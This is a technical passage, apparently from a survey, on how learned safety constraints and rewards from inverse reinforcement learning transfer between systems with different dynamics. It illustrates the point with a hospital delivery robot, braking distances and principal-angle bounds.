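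Kim and colleagues showed this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The learner had to infer the walls, and each of the ten tasks had its own goal. A network trained on one task learned nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Averaging the outputs of ten separately trained networks, or taking their maximum, didn't work either. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze.

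Recovering a constraint exactly is much harder. Kim and colleagues give one sufficient condition, which requires as many distinct demonstrator policies as there are state-action pairs, with the constraint keeping each policy from a higher reward. A grid of 100 cells with four actions would need 400 policies to meet this condition. They also prove a weaker guarantee that, with enough tasks, the learner will be nearly as safe as the demonstrators on average over new tasks of the same kind. Both results assume that the dynamics stay the same.

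### Failure sets and backward reachable tubes

When the dynamics change, it matters which of two sets of states the learner has found. The failure set contains states where the harm has already happened, such as a car touching a tree. The backward reachable tube also contains states where the harm has become unavoidable, such as a car one meter from the tree at full speed. Demonstrators who never hit a tree never enter either set.

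Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that inverse constraint learning recovers the tube. Write F for the failure set and BRT(F) for its tube under the demonstrator's dynamics. Their lemma compares two problems:

- maximize performance without ever entering F;
- maximize performance without ever entering BRT(F).

Avoiding the failure set and avoiding the tube are problems with the same solutions. The tube contains the failure set, so a policy that stays out of the tube also stays out of the failure set. Any policy that enters the tube ends up in the failure set, so a policy that never fails never enters the tube. Both problems therefore allow the same policies, and the same ones are best. As a result, we cannot tell from safe demonstrations which of the two sets the demonstrator had in mind.

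The theorem then follows one round of the game. The learner begins with no constraint, and its entropy bonus spreads it over all states. A classifier learns to tell the learner's states from the demonstrator's. If ρ_L(s) and ρ_D(s) measure how often the learner and the demonstrator visit state s, the best classifier is

ĉ(s) = log(ρ_L(s) / ρ_D(s)).

This is infinite wherever the demonstrator never goes. The demonstrator never enters the tube, and its entropy bonus makes it visit every state outside the tube at least occasionally. So ĉ is infinite exactly on BRT(F), and the learner recovers the tube after a single round.

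The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The learner solves both steps exactly, and the classifier can be any function of the state.
- The demonstrator knows the true constraint, never violates it and is otherwise the best possible, counting the entropy bonus.
- The demonstrations cover every safe state. With several tasks, they only have to do so jointly.
- The learner knows the reward and trains under the demonstrator's dynamics.

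A further condition is that the demonstrator avoids every state in the tube, meaning every state from which the worst possible disturbance, such as a gust of wind, could force a failure. A demonstrator who takes chances may pass through such a state without failing, and the learned set would then be smaller than the tube.

Full coverage is the least realistic assumption for human demonstrators, yet 12 of the 18 lines of work that Liu and colleagues tabulate assume it. If porters always start braking early, their records won't include the later states from which braking would still have worked, and the learner will forbid those states along with the tube.

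### An agile car and a sluggish one

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on two simulated cars, which had to reach various goals without touching a round obstacle of radius 1. Both cars move forward at a speed of 0.6 unless the driver intervenes, and a disturbance can push them at up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile car can change its speed by up to 1.5 and turn at a rate of up to 1.5. For the sluggish car, both limits are 0.7.

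The agile car can reverse at 0.9, which is faster than any disturbance can push it, so its tube is hardly larger than the obstacle. The sluggish car can reverse at only 0.1, so its tube extends well in front of the obstacle.

For each car, trained policies with access to the obstacle's location generated demonstrations for about 200 start-goal pairs. Qadri and colleagues ran Kim and colleagues' method on these demonstrations for five rounds and calculated the true tubes separately with a numerical solver. The learned constraint resembled the true tube in both cases, and they attribute the errors to parts of the space with few demonstrations. The experiment has only three state variables and one obstacle, but it shows that the theorem still approximately describes the outcome when the solver is imperfect.

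Earlier work missed the problem because researchers in this field commonly use agile robots. The tubes of these robots almost coincide with their failure sets, so the learned constraint looked like the true one.

### Braking before a wall

An invented example shows what happens when a tube from one system is applied to another. A vehicle drives toward a wall, and the failure set is the wall. A vehicle moving at speed v and decelerating at b stops within a distance of v²/(2b). At 10 meters per second, a vehicle that brakes at 8 meters per second squared must therefore stay at least 6.25 meters from the wall, and one that brakes at 2 must stay at least 25 meters away. A learner that watches only the first vehicle will learn to require 6.25 meters at that speed and shorter distances at lower speeds.

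Whether this rule is safe on the other vehicle depends on how the vehicle uses it. A planner predicts where each course of action leads under the vehicle's own dynamics and chooses one that never breaks the rule. A filter checks only whether the current state is allowed and brakes if it isn't.

| Rule learned from | Used on | With a planner | With a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong brakes (6.25 m) | Weak brakes | Brakes 25 m from the wall and stops in time | Brakes at 6.25 m and hits the wall at 8.7 m/s |
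| Weak brakes (25 m) | Strong brakes | Safe, but keeps four times the necessary distance | Safe, but keeps four times the necessary distance |

The planner works out the extra stopping distance that the weak brakes need. If it were still moving at 10 meters per second 24 meters from the wall, every prediction would end inside the forbidden region, so it brakes before that point. The filter makes no predictions and allows full speed until 6.25 meters from the wall, where braking reduces the speed by less than a seventh before impact.

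Qadri and colleagues analyze transfer only for planners, and they rely on argument rather than experiment. By the lemma, a less agile target loses nothing by using the learned constraint if the source system is so agile that its tube equals the failure set. A constraint learned from a source less agile than the target makes the target avoid states it could handle, and sometimes leaves no permitted plan. For example, a vehicle with strong brakes that starts 20 meters from the wall at 10 meters per second has already broken the 25-meter rule, although it could easily stop.

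They also conclude that a constraint from a moderately agile system makes a less agile one too cautious. The braking example contradicts this, since the planner with weak brakes keeps exactly the 25 meters it needs. The constraint also adds no unnecessary caution in any other case where the source's tube lies inside the target's, because a target that can stay out of the failure set can do so without entering its own tube, and therefore without entering the smaller one.

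The delivery robot is an example of the dangerous direction of transfer. In the opening example, a porter moving at 1.5 meters per second starts braking two meters from the patient and stops 1.25 meters away. The learner's data contain no trolley at full speed within two meters of a patient, so it places the constraint's boundary there. On Hospital B's floors, a robot that uses this constraint as a filter starts braking at two meters and is still moving at half a meter per second when it reaches the patient. If the robot instead plans ahead using its own braking distance of 2.25 meters, it starts braking at 3.5 meters and stops where the porter did. It then brakes 0.75 meters earlier than safety requires, because it keeps the porter's margin.

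To plan, the robot needs either an accurate model of how it brakes on polished floors or practice on them. If the model overestimates how well the robot brakes, the planner makes the same mistake as the filter.

### Learning under several kinds of dynamics

Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations under different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. Each learned constraint contains the failure set, so their intersection does too, and it should contain fewer other states as the systems become more varied. They propose this as future work and did not test it.

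With the two vehicles, the intersection is the 6.25-meter rule. It gets close to the wall only if one of the vehicles can stop almost at once. But a planner doesn't need a constraint that close to the wall. By the argument above, it loses nothing as long as the forbidden set contains the failure set and lies inside the target's own tube. One source system at least as agile as the target is enough for this. Hospital A could record porters with empty trolleys, which stop faster than the loaded robot.

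An intersection also accumulates errors, because it allows a dangerous state if any one of the learned constraints misses that state. If three constraints each miss 5% of the dangerous states independently, their intersection misses about 14%. Even without errors, the intersection is the wrong choice for a filter, which is safe only if it forbids the target's entire tube. The designer would have to use demonstrations from a system no more agile than the target and accept the extra caution.

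### Features that leave out the dynamics

Qadri and colleagues also suggest letting the constraint depend only on features that have the same meaning under any dynamics. Suppose the learner in the braking example sees the distance to the wall but not the speed. Drivers who park against the wall pass through every distance on the way, so the learner can forbid only the wall itself. A planner can use this constraint with any brakes.

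Leaving out speed works here because touching the wall counts as a failure at any speed. For the hospital robot, failure means moving within half a meter of a patient. Porters often stand still beside patients, so a constraint learned from distance alone would forbid nothing. The designer therefore has to know roughly what the constraint is about before choosing the features.

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) ran an early transfer experiment of this kind in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their method replaces Scobee and Sastry's list of candidate constraints with a neural network and discourages constraints stricter than the demonstrations require. The demonstrator was a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for moving away from its starting point. It could move backward more easily than forward, but the constraint forbade positions more than 3 units behind the start.

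Anwar and colleagues then applied the learned constraint to the same robot with two legs disabled, and to a simple point-like robot with a new task, moving in a circle of radius 10. For the point-like robot, they trained the constraint on position alone, since the two bodies have nothing else in common. Both robots learned new policies under the constraint and matched the performance of demonstrators that had access to it.

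Anwar and colleagues compared their method with a plain classifier and an adaptation of a standard imitation method. Under the constraints learned by these two alternatives, the new robots never violated the true constraint, but they earned less than a robot that ignored it, even though violating it ended the episode immediately. The learned constraints forbade far too much. The adapted imitation method had performed as well as Anwar and colleagues' own on the original robot, so the difference between the two appeared only after the transfer.

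The experiment is a favorable case because the constraint is a fixed line on the floor and each robot trained in a simulator of its own dynamics, and so counts as a planner in the sense used here. A robot with a long stopping distance that used the constraint as a filter would have been a harder test.

### Separating the constraint from the task

Even when the dynamics stay the same, a learned constraint may contain parts of the old task, as when it closes corridors that the recorded deliveries didn't use. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, try to remove these parts. They first learn one overall reward r that explains the demonstrations, then split it as

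r = r_task + r_constraint.

The designer lists the features that the task reward may use, such as the distance to the goal. The method finds the task reward that comes closest to reproducing the demonstrator's behavior on its own, and treats whatever remains as the constraint. Unlike the methods described so far, it doesn't require the task reward to be known in advance.

Jang and colleagues tested it with a simulated tray that had to carry an object to a goal without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. The learner saw 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. They then trained new policies under the learned constraint and ran them in 6,000 test environments with three kinds of object. Objects of different shapes tip differently, so the test environments varied in their dynamics as well as in their starting points and goals.

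Jang and colleagues' method succeeded in up to 89.1% of cases. With the two new objects, it outperformed the next best method, from Anwar and colleagues, by up to 72%. Anwar and colleagues' method and two others had performed about equally well with the original object and familiar starting points, but the success rates of all three fell drastically when the object changed. Jang and colleagues suspect that the constraints these three methods learned still contained parts of the original task. In a separate navigation test, the constraints from the other methods correlated strongly with the true task reward, while those from Jang and colleagues' method hardly did.

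A real robot arm also learned the tilt constraint from 16 demonstrations with the bar and then carried a T-shaped object without tilting it far. *ILCL* (2025), which presents a method for constraints on how events unfold over time, reports similar transfer. In that work, a robot learned in simulation to keep stable contact while fitting a peg into a shallow hole, and then did so in new real-world settings.

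A constraint learned separately from the task still depends on the demonstrator's dynamics. A constraint learned with a bar would allow the steepest tilt from which the bar can recover, but a T-shaped object may be unable to recover from that tilt. The new policies worked because they were trained with the new objects. The separation also depends on the designer's list of task features, since anything missing from the list ends up in the constraint.

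A hard constraint, which rules out states and actions altogether, carries over more reliably than a penalty absorbed into the reward. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learned hard constraint keeps the target system from taking any action that, in both environments, is ruled out by the constraint and would earn more reward than what the demonstrator does. They also tested learned constraints in four small grid worlds, raising the chance of a random move from 5% to 10% and the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to as much as 15. The constraints still led to policies without violations.

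The proof does not cover actions that are dangerous only in the target environment. For example, driving at 10 meters per second with 20 meters left is safe with strong brakes but fatal with weak ones. A demonstrator with strong brakes does this routinely, so no constraint learned from its behavior will forbid it.

### Locating the violation itself

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, separate the dynamics from the constraint by first learning a model of the dynamics from the demonstrations. The conditions for an optimal path then contain one term for the dynamics and another for the constraint, and the constraint term can be nonzero only where the path is at the limit. A driver who brakes as late as possible reaches the limit only at the wall, so these conditions can locate the constraint at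 the wall even though the driver starts braking 6.25 meters earlier.

Recovering a constraint works best when the designer already knows its form. In one test, the learner was given the rule that a simulated running robot had to stay on one side of a wall, but not the wall's position. From a single demonstration, it placed the wall at −2.98, close to the true position of −3. With the same wall, the estimate was −2.05 for a four-legged robot, whose demonstrations fitted the conditions for optimality less well.

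When the form is unknown, the method makes random, often large, changes to the demonstrator's actions and uses the learned model to predict what would have followed. It keeps the variations that would have earned more reward than the demonstrator did. If the demonstrator was optimal, each of these variations must break the constraint. The proof gives a value of minus infinity to any variation that ends in a state from which failure is unavoidable, so a variation must actually violate the constraint to qualify, and entering the tube is not enough.

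The version used in practice is less strict. It estimates the value of the final state from the demonstrators' records, which contain no doomed states. It also raises the average cost along the whole variation, including the steps before the violation. For the running robot, none of the selected variations violated the constraint at the first step, while 83% did at the last step.

In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas as a share of the area that either covers. Their method averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for the best alternative, which also had access to demonstrations that might break the constraint. But they measured this for a vehicle at rest. A vehicle at rest outside an obstacle can stay there, so at zero speed the tube and the failure set are the same. The method finds obstacles more accurately, but the scores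 don't establish whether the learned constraint would still include the demonstrator's braking distance at 10 meters per second. Repeating the measurement at speed would settle this, as would moving the constraint to a vehicle with different brakes.

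## Choosing where to collect demonstrations so that a reward carries over

Qadri and colleagues showed that a learned constraint depends on the dynamics of the system that produced the demonstrations. Learned rewards have a similar weakness. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, and the designer then trains a policy on that reward in the target environment. A norm can enter the reward as a penalty, say 100 points for each near-collision. But many rewards explain the same behavior, and some of them lead to different behavior once actions have different consequences. Demonstrations from a second environment can rule out many of the wrong rewards. The methods in this section rely on differences in dynamics, unlike invariance-based reward learning, which relies on differences between demonstrators.

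### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell described the main source of ambiguity in 1999. Give every state s a number h(s), called its potential, and change the reward r to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + h(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′).

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and γ is the weight on a reward that arrives one step later. Each step subtracts the expected potential of the next state, and the next step adds it back. Every policy therefore gains the same total, the potential of the starting state, so the best policy doesn't change. But the terms cancel only under the dynamics P in the formula.

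Suppose the true reward in the invented hospital example is −1 for the minute lost by slowing and −100 for a near-collision. In Hospital A, near-collisions follow 1% of slow passes and 6% of passes at normal speed. In the version of Hospital B where patients step out in front of slow trolleys, the rates are 7% and 6%. We can shape the reward by giving a near-collision a potential of 100 and everything else a potential of zero, with γ = 1. With Hospital A's rates, the shaped reward is then 0 for the near-collision itself, −(1 + 0.01 × 100) = −2 for passing slowly, and −(0.06 × 100) = −6 for passing at normal speed.

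| Expected total per pass | A, slow | A, normal | B, slow | B, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −2 | −6 | −8 | −6 |
| Shaped reward | −2 | −6 | −2 | −6 |

Both the true reward and the shaped reward favor slowing in Hospital A. In Hospital B, the true reward favors normal speed, but the shaped reward still favors slowing. This is because the shaped reward penalizes speed near patients, which reproduces the porters' habit, instead of penalizing the near-collisions they slowed down to avoid.

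### What one environment leaves open

Inferring a reward from demonstrations requires assuming how the demonstrator's actions depend on that reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption a behavioral model. They analyze demonstrators who always act optimally and two kinds who favor better actions but sometimes choose worse ones. They show that, for a wide class of behavioral models, demonstrations from one environment cannot guarantee a reward that transfers to an environment with different dynamics.

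Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the state, the action and the action's outcome. In Hospital A, a 100-point penalty for each near-collision has the same effect as a flat penalty equal to its average there, which is 1 point for a slow pass and 6 for a normal one. More records from Hospital A would not help to tell the two penalties apart.

### What a second environment adds

Suppose porters follow the rule that most of this theory assumes, in which the logarithm of the odds of slowing equals the difference in total reward between slowing and not slowing. The difference is 4 points in Hospital A, so porters there slow for 98.2% of patients. In Hospital B it is −2 points, and they slow for 11.9%. Let c be the cost of slowing and k the cost of a near-collision, both unknown to the learner. The two percentages give

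- 0.05k − c = 4 in Hospital A;
- −0.01k − c = −2 in Hospital B.

The first equation alone has infinitely many solutions, including k = 0 and c = −4, which is the shaped reward. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.06k = 6, so k = 100 and c = 1.

The porters' occasional lapses make it possible to tell how much better one action is than the other in each hospital. If porters always took the better action, the records would show only which action was better, and the equations would become inequalities.

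Two environments can suffice in general for the same reason. For a demonstrator with this kind of randomness, records from one environment determine the reward up to potential shaping. The possible shaping changes form a linear subspace U, the set of all vectors (E − γP)h, where h lists the potential of each state. The matrix E copies each state's potential to every action available there, and P averages the potentials of the next states. Records from two environments with dynamics P⁰ and P¹ leave only the changes that belong to both environments' subspaces.

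This intersection always contains the constants, since adding the same number to every reward never affects behavior. Cao and colleagues in 2021 and Rolland and colleagues in 2022 studied when it contains nothing else. The condition is

rank [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1,

where |S| is the number of states and the brackets place the two matrices side by side. Each matrix has |S| independent columns. The shared constants always make one of the 2|S| columns redundant, and the condition requires that no others are.

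A hospital can look very different from Hospital A and still provide no new information about the reward. If near-collisions were 5 points more likely there at both speeds, slowing would still reduce the risk by 5 points, and the new equation would be the same as the first. The designer needs a place where the choice of speed has a different effect.

### Why only a constant may remain

The main result on transfer in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) is that a reward must be known up to a constant to work exactly under arbitrary new dynamics and safety limits. Any neighborhood of the source dynamics, however small, contains two sets of dynamics such that every reward that differs from the true one by more than a constant leads to the wrong behavior in at least one of them.

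This requirement applies when the target environment is unknown. If the designer knows the target's dynamics, some ambiguity is harmless, because two rewards that differ by a shaping change for the target produce the same behavior there. The shaped reward, for example, would work in a hospital where slowing also prevented 5 points of risk.

### A reward with the wrong sign

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows exactly how often the demonstrator takes each action. With finite records, a learner can satisfy the condition and still recover a useless reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows this in an example with two states and two actions, each numbered 0 and 1. The true reward is 1 point for each step in state 1 and nothing in state 0, with γ = 0.9. Demonstrators also receive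 a bonus for varying their actions, which makes their behavior random in the same way as the porters'.

In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 75% whatever the demonstrator does. In the second, that probability is 25%, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for every β above zero.

Suppose the learner recovers the true reward with its sign reversed, so that being in state 1 loses a point. In the first environment, actions have no effect, so the demonstrator chooses between them evenly under either reward. In the second, only the choice in state 0 affects the total, and only slightly. With β = 0.01, the demonstrator takes action 0 there about 49.8% of the time; under the reversed reward, it would do so about 50.2% of the time. Telling these apart reliably would take roughly 200,000 recorded choices. Under the reversed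 reward, the demonstrator's behavior earns only about 0.0001 points less than the best possible total.

In a third environment, action 0 stays in state 0, action 1 leads from state 0 to state 1, and neither action leaves state 1. (The formula printed in the paper describes a different environment, apparently by mistake, but the paper's results match this one.) At each step in state 0, a policy trained on the true reward leaves with probability 79%, and a policy trained on the reversed reward leaves with probability 4%. When the two starting states are equally likely, the first policy earns a discounted total of about 16.20, including the bonus for variety, and the second earns 11.39, a loss of about 4.81.

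The hospitals can have the same problem. Suppose the designer replaces Hospital B with one that differs from A only in that 1.1% of slow passes end in a near-collision. Porters there slow for 98.0% of patients, compared with 98.2% at A, and the learner can estimate the near-collision penalty only from that difference. With 10,000 passes from each hospital, the typical sampling error in the difference is as large as the difference itself. If both samples showed 98.2%, the learner would infer that the penalty is zero.

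### Principal angles

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure based on the principal angles between the two shaping subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. It is always zero here because both subspaces contain the constants. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair. It is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds, and the larger it is, the more error the learner can tolerate. In the two-state example, the second angle is about 0.4 degrees when β is 0.01 and 36 degrees when β is 0.75, the largest value allowed.

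Their first theorem covers two demonstrators who share a reward. Suppose that, judged by the recovered reward, each comes within ε of the best possible total. A policy trained on that reward then loses at most

ε / (C sin²(θ₂/2))

in any environment, where θ₂ is the second principal angle and C is a constant that depends on the problem. For small angles, halving the angle makes the bound four times as large. With C fixed, the bound for β = 0.01 is about 9,000 times the bound for β = 0.75.

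For a single demonstrator, the second theorem bounds the loss in a new environment by a constant times the larger of two terms. One depends on ε, and the other is D² sin²(θ_max), where D is the greatest distance between any two candidate rewards and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the source and target dynamics. More demonstrations reduce only the first term. A reward learned in one hospital is therefore safe to use in another whose shaping subspace is almost the same, but even perfect records do not extend the guarantee to hospitals with very different dynamics.

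A designer choosing a second source should look for a large second angle. One check of whether a single source is enough for a known target is that the largest angle should be small. Both calculations require estimates of the dynamics, and errors in those estimates produce proportional errors in the sines of the angles.

The theorems are more useful for comparing sources than for guaranteeing a particular loss. For the usual behavioral model, the constant in the first bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with how far ahead the demonstrator looks. In the two-state example, that factor alone is e²⁰, or about 485 million. The bounds also get worse as demonstrators become more consistent, so porters who almost never lapse are harder to learn from.

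A simulation by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour supports the comparison between angles. They used a grid in which wind sometimes pushes the agent one cell further. They learned a reward from two demonstrators, one in a north wind and one in an east wind, then trained policies in a south wind and in a windless grid where the actions had swapped directions. When the wind was stronger, the second angle between the two sources was larger and the rewards transferred better to both new environments.

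### Restricting the reward instead

A designer with only one source can limit which rewards the learner considers. If the designer already knew that porters lose 1 point for a minute's delay, the equation for Hospital A would become 0.05k − 1 = 4, which gives k = 100 without a second hospital.

The 2023 paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour generalizes this idea. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and no combination of those features is a shaping change, one environment determines the reward exactly. Hospital A doesn't meet the second condition. Even with the right features, delay and near-collisions, it leaves c and k undetermined because a combination of the two is a shaping change.

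Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose the simpler restriction that the true reward depends only on the state. They argue that demonstrations from one environment are then enough if rank(P − I) = |S| − 1, where P now gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state under the demonstrator's policy, and I is the identity matrix. They say this condition can't be tested in practice because the dynamics are unknown, but they expect real environments to meet it.

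However, the condition is not sufficient. The first environment in the two-state example meets it, and the true reward there depends only on the state, but a designer can't learn anything about that reward from the demonstrator's actions because they have no effect. A designer who relies on a state-only reward therefore also has to check that the demonstrator's choices change what happens next.

### Letting the learner choose

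Demonstrations usually cost more than changes to the environment. A laboratory can easily change an object's weight or friction, but it needs a skilled person for each recording. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose which of several available dynamics the demonstrator faces next.

Their method begins with a warm-up phase that cycles through all the available dynamics until the reward estimate is roughly right. In the active phase, it asks for a demonstration wherever the remaining information is greatest. To measure this, it calculates a matrix H_P for each set of dynamics P, which describes how strongly the best behavior under P responds to small changes in the reward. If a change has no effect on behavior under P, demonstrations there cannot reveal it. With H as the sum of these matrices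 over the demonstrations collected so far, the score is

g(P) = ‖H^(−1/2) H_P H^(−1/2)‖.

The score g(P) is high if behavior under P depends on parts of the reward the learner knows little about. Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the learned reward's loss under P is at most g(P) times a quantity that is the same for all the available dynamics. This bound is therefore largest for the dynamics where the learner has the most left to learn.

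After n rounds, the largest loss across the available dynamics is of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. The number of available dynamics affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. For a target outside the available set, the loss has a second term if behavior there depends on parts of the reward that none of the available dynamics reveal. More demonstrations from the available set do not reduce this term, so the designer has to add a different environment.

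These guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- The reward is a weighted sum of known features.
- All demonstrations come from the same reward.
- The demonstrator is optimal for that reward, apart from randomness of a known strength.

If the demonstrator is suboptimal, the bounds gain an error proportional to the shortfall, which may be substantial for human demonstrators. Skalse and Abate point out that standard behavioral models leave out some of the ways people discount the future and respond to risk, and they cite experiments in which a wrong model caused large errors in the learned reward.

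Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and five actions. The learner could choose among ten sets of dynamics and collected 100 demonstrations. The table shows the greatest loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new sets of dynamics. In the "evenly different" collections, rewards learned under one set of dynamics transferred about equally badly to all the others, while in the "unevenly different" collections, some transferred much better than others.

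| How the learner chose | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One set of dynamics throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |

In the collections where the dynamics differ from each other about equally, most of the gain comes from using more than one set of dynamics, and taking them in turn works almost as well as actively choosing among them. Active choice matters more when some of the available dynamics give the same information about the reward and others do not.

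The largest reduction in demonstrations came in a test with 100 random mazes, where active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that taking the mazes in turn reached with 100. The proofs require a warm-up, so they do not cover this result. With a warm-up that used a third of the demonstrations, active choice caught up after about 60. Villin and colleagues consider their warm-up too cautious, but a designer cannot calculate the length that the theory requires, because it depends on the unknown reward.

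The learner often chose mazes in which the demonstrator could not reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the demonstrator wanders evenly among the cells it can reach, which shows that those cells are equally good. A hospital designer could record porters where speed doesn't affect the risk of a near-collision. Their choices there would reveal the penalty they attach to slowing down, and the designer could then solve Hospital A's equation for the near-collision penalty.

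Assuming that porters in different hospitals share a reward is demanding, because they may care about different things. With two hospitals and two unknown costs, the equations have a solution even when the porters' rewards differ, so finding one doesn't show that they share a reward. A third hospital would at least allow a check, because one pair of costs would then have to fit three slowing rates.

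### Constraints folded into the reward

A porter may also be keeping to a limit instead of weighing risk against time. Suppose Hospital A requires that no more than 2% of passes by patients end in a near-collision, and porters otherwise care only about the minute they lose by slowing. Near-collisions occur in 1% of passes when porters slow and 6% when they don't, so they have to slow for at least 80% of patients (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%). Slowing for more would take more time, so they slow for exactly 80%.

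A learner that knows nothing of the limit can explain this behavior with a penalty. The log-odds of slowing for 80% of patients are 1.39, so the penalty k has to satisfy 0.05k − 1 = 1.39, which gives about 48 points per near-collision. The earlier paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proves that such a penalty exists in general when demonstrators have this kind of randomness and some policy satisfies the limits with room to spare. Their result can be written as

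r_penalized = r − Σ_i ξ_i ψ_i,

where ψ_i is the cost that the i-th limit restricts and ξ_i is the penalty weight. In the source, the best policy for the penalized reward is the same as the best policy for the original reward under the limits.

The weights depend on the dynamics and on how strict the limits are. Here are the results if the designer keeps the 48-point penalty in two other invented hospitals with the same 2% limit.

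| Near-collision rate, slow / normal | Share of slow passes needed | Share under the penalty | Resulting near-collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% / 6% (Hospital A) | 80% | 80% | 2.0% |
| 1.5% / 4% | 80% | 55% | 2.6% |
| 1% / 10% | 89% | 96% | 1.3% |

In the second hospital, slowing reduces risk less per pass, so the penalty no longer makes the policy slow often enough to stay within the limit. In the third, slowing reduces risk more, and the policy slows more often than the limit requires.

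Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour found a similar failure when they changed the limits in a grid of 36 cells with two restricted areas. A reward learned without modeling the limits, with a separate feature for every cell, led to a loss of only 0.01 under the original limits but 0.59 after they lifted them. When they used the same features but included the limits in learning, the loss after lifting them was only 0.0017. Yue and colleagues also describe a trade-off between simplifying the learning problem and obtaining a result that generalizes.

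A drawback of modeling the limit separately is that once the limit determines what porters do, the designer cannot tell from their behavior how much they want to hurry. Porters who lose 1 point by slowing and porters who lose 10 would both slow for exactly 80% of patients in Hospital A. To learn the rest of the reward, the designer may therefore need records from times when the limit does not constrain the porters. A designer who knows the limit can calculate the necessary share of slow passes for any hospital from its two near-collision rates.

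## Sorting the assumptions into those data can test and those they cannot

Learned penalties for near-collisions, transport formulas and learned constraints are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. Pearl and Bareinboim note that nonexperimental data cannot supply causal assumptions, although data can contradict some of what those assumptions imply. The table lists the assumptions used so far and what could contradict each one before the robot starts work in Hospital B.

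| Assumption | What would refute it | Data needed | What stays untestable before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The selection nodes are in the right places | A variable without a node responds differently to its causes in the two hospitals | The variable and its causes, recorded in both | Mechanisms whose causes nobody records |
| No hidden causes | An independence that the diagram implies fails, or an experiment disagrees with the adjusted records | Records for the independences, an experiment for the rest | Hidden causes in B, unless B runs its own experiment |
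| Overlap | A kind of situation occurs in B but never in A | Counts of the same features in both | Features nobody records |
| Invariance beyond the sampled environments | The relation changes in a further environment | Records from that environment | Every environment not yet sampled |
| The model of how the demonstrator chooses | Porters' choices depart from its predictions | Choices under several kinds of dynamics, with what came before them | How to divide behavior between wishes and mistakes |
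| The norm itself is the same | People in B demand something else | Interviews, complaints and written rules from B | Exceptions for situations nobody there has faced |

Most of these tests rely on another assumption in the table. Suppose patients in Hospital B step out in front of slow trolleys more often than patients in Hospital A. Patients in Hospital B may respond differently to slow trolleys, which would justify adding a selection node, but crowding could produce the same records by both slowing porters down and making patients step out. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that hidden common causes can make P(z | x) differ between two populations while P(z | do(x)) is the same in both. Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that sets the trolley's speed.

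Records can also fail to reveal a hidden cause. Hospital A's diagram implies that paint does not help to predict slowing once we know whether a patient is nearby, and this holds in the records. But every independence the diagram implies would still hold if wet floors affected both slowing and near-collisions. A coin-toss experiment would reveal the effect of wet floors, because its results would differ from the rates calculated from the porters' records, but only at the hospital that ran it.

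### Red wristbands

Pearl and Bareinboim's example of language skill as a proxy for age shows how little we may be able to learn from the recorded variables. In an invented version for the robot, nobody now records frailty, but a camera can count the patients who wear a red wristband. Half of the patients in Hospital A are frail. There, 90% of frail patients and 10% of sturdy ones wear a wristband, so half of all patients wear one. In Hospital B, 18% do, and two explanations fit this figure equally well.

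| Hospital B | Fewer frail patients | Different wristband rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are frail | 10% | 50% |
| Frail patients with a band | 90% | 34% |
| Sturdy patients with a band | 10% | 2% |
| All patients with a band | 18% | 18% |
| Band wearers who are frail | 50% | 94% |
| Points of risk that slowing prevents | 1.8 | 5 |

The last row uses the earlier experimental results, in which slowing prevents 9 points of risk for frail patients and 1 for sturdy ones.

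A designer might treat the wristband like frailty and reweight by it. In Hospital A, slowing prevents 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 points for patients with a band and 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 for patients without one. With Hospital B's shares, this gives 0.18 × 8.2 + 0.82 × 1.8 = 2.95, or about 3.0 points, which is wrong under both explanations. With w for the wristband and f for frailty, the rate that the designer needs for each group in Hospital B is

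P*(y | do(x), w) = Σ_f P(y | do(x), f) P*(f | w).

The designer used Hospital A's P(f | w) in place of P*(f | w), and these differ whichever explanation is true. In technical terms, the wristband is not S-admissible. If slowing has to prevent more than 3 points to justify the delay, a robot relying on the estimate will keep its speed. That is the right decision if few patients are frail but the wrong one if half are.

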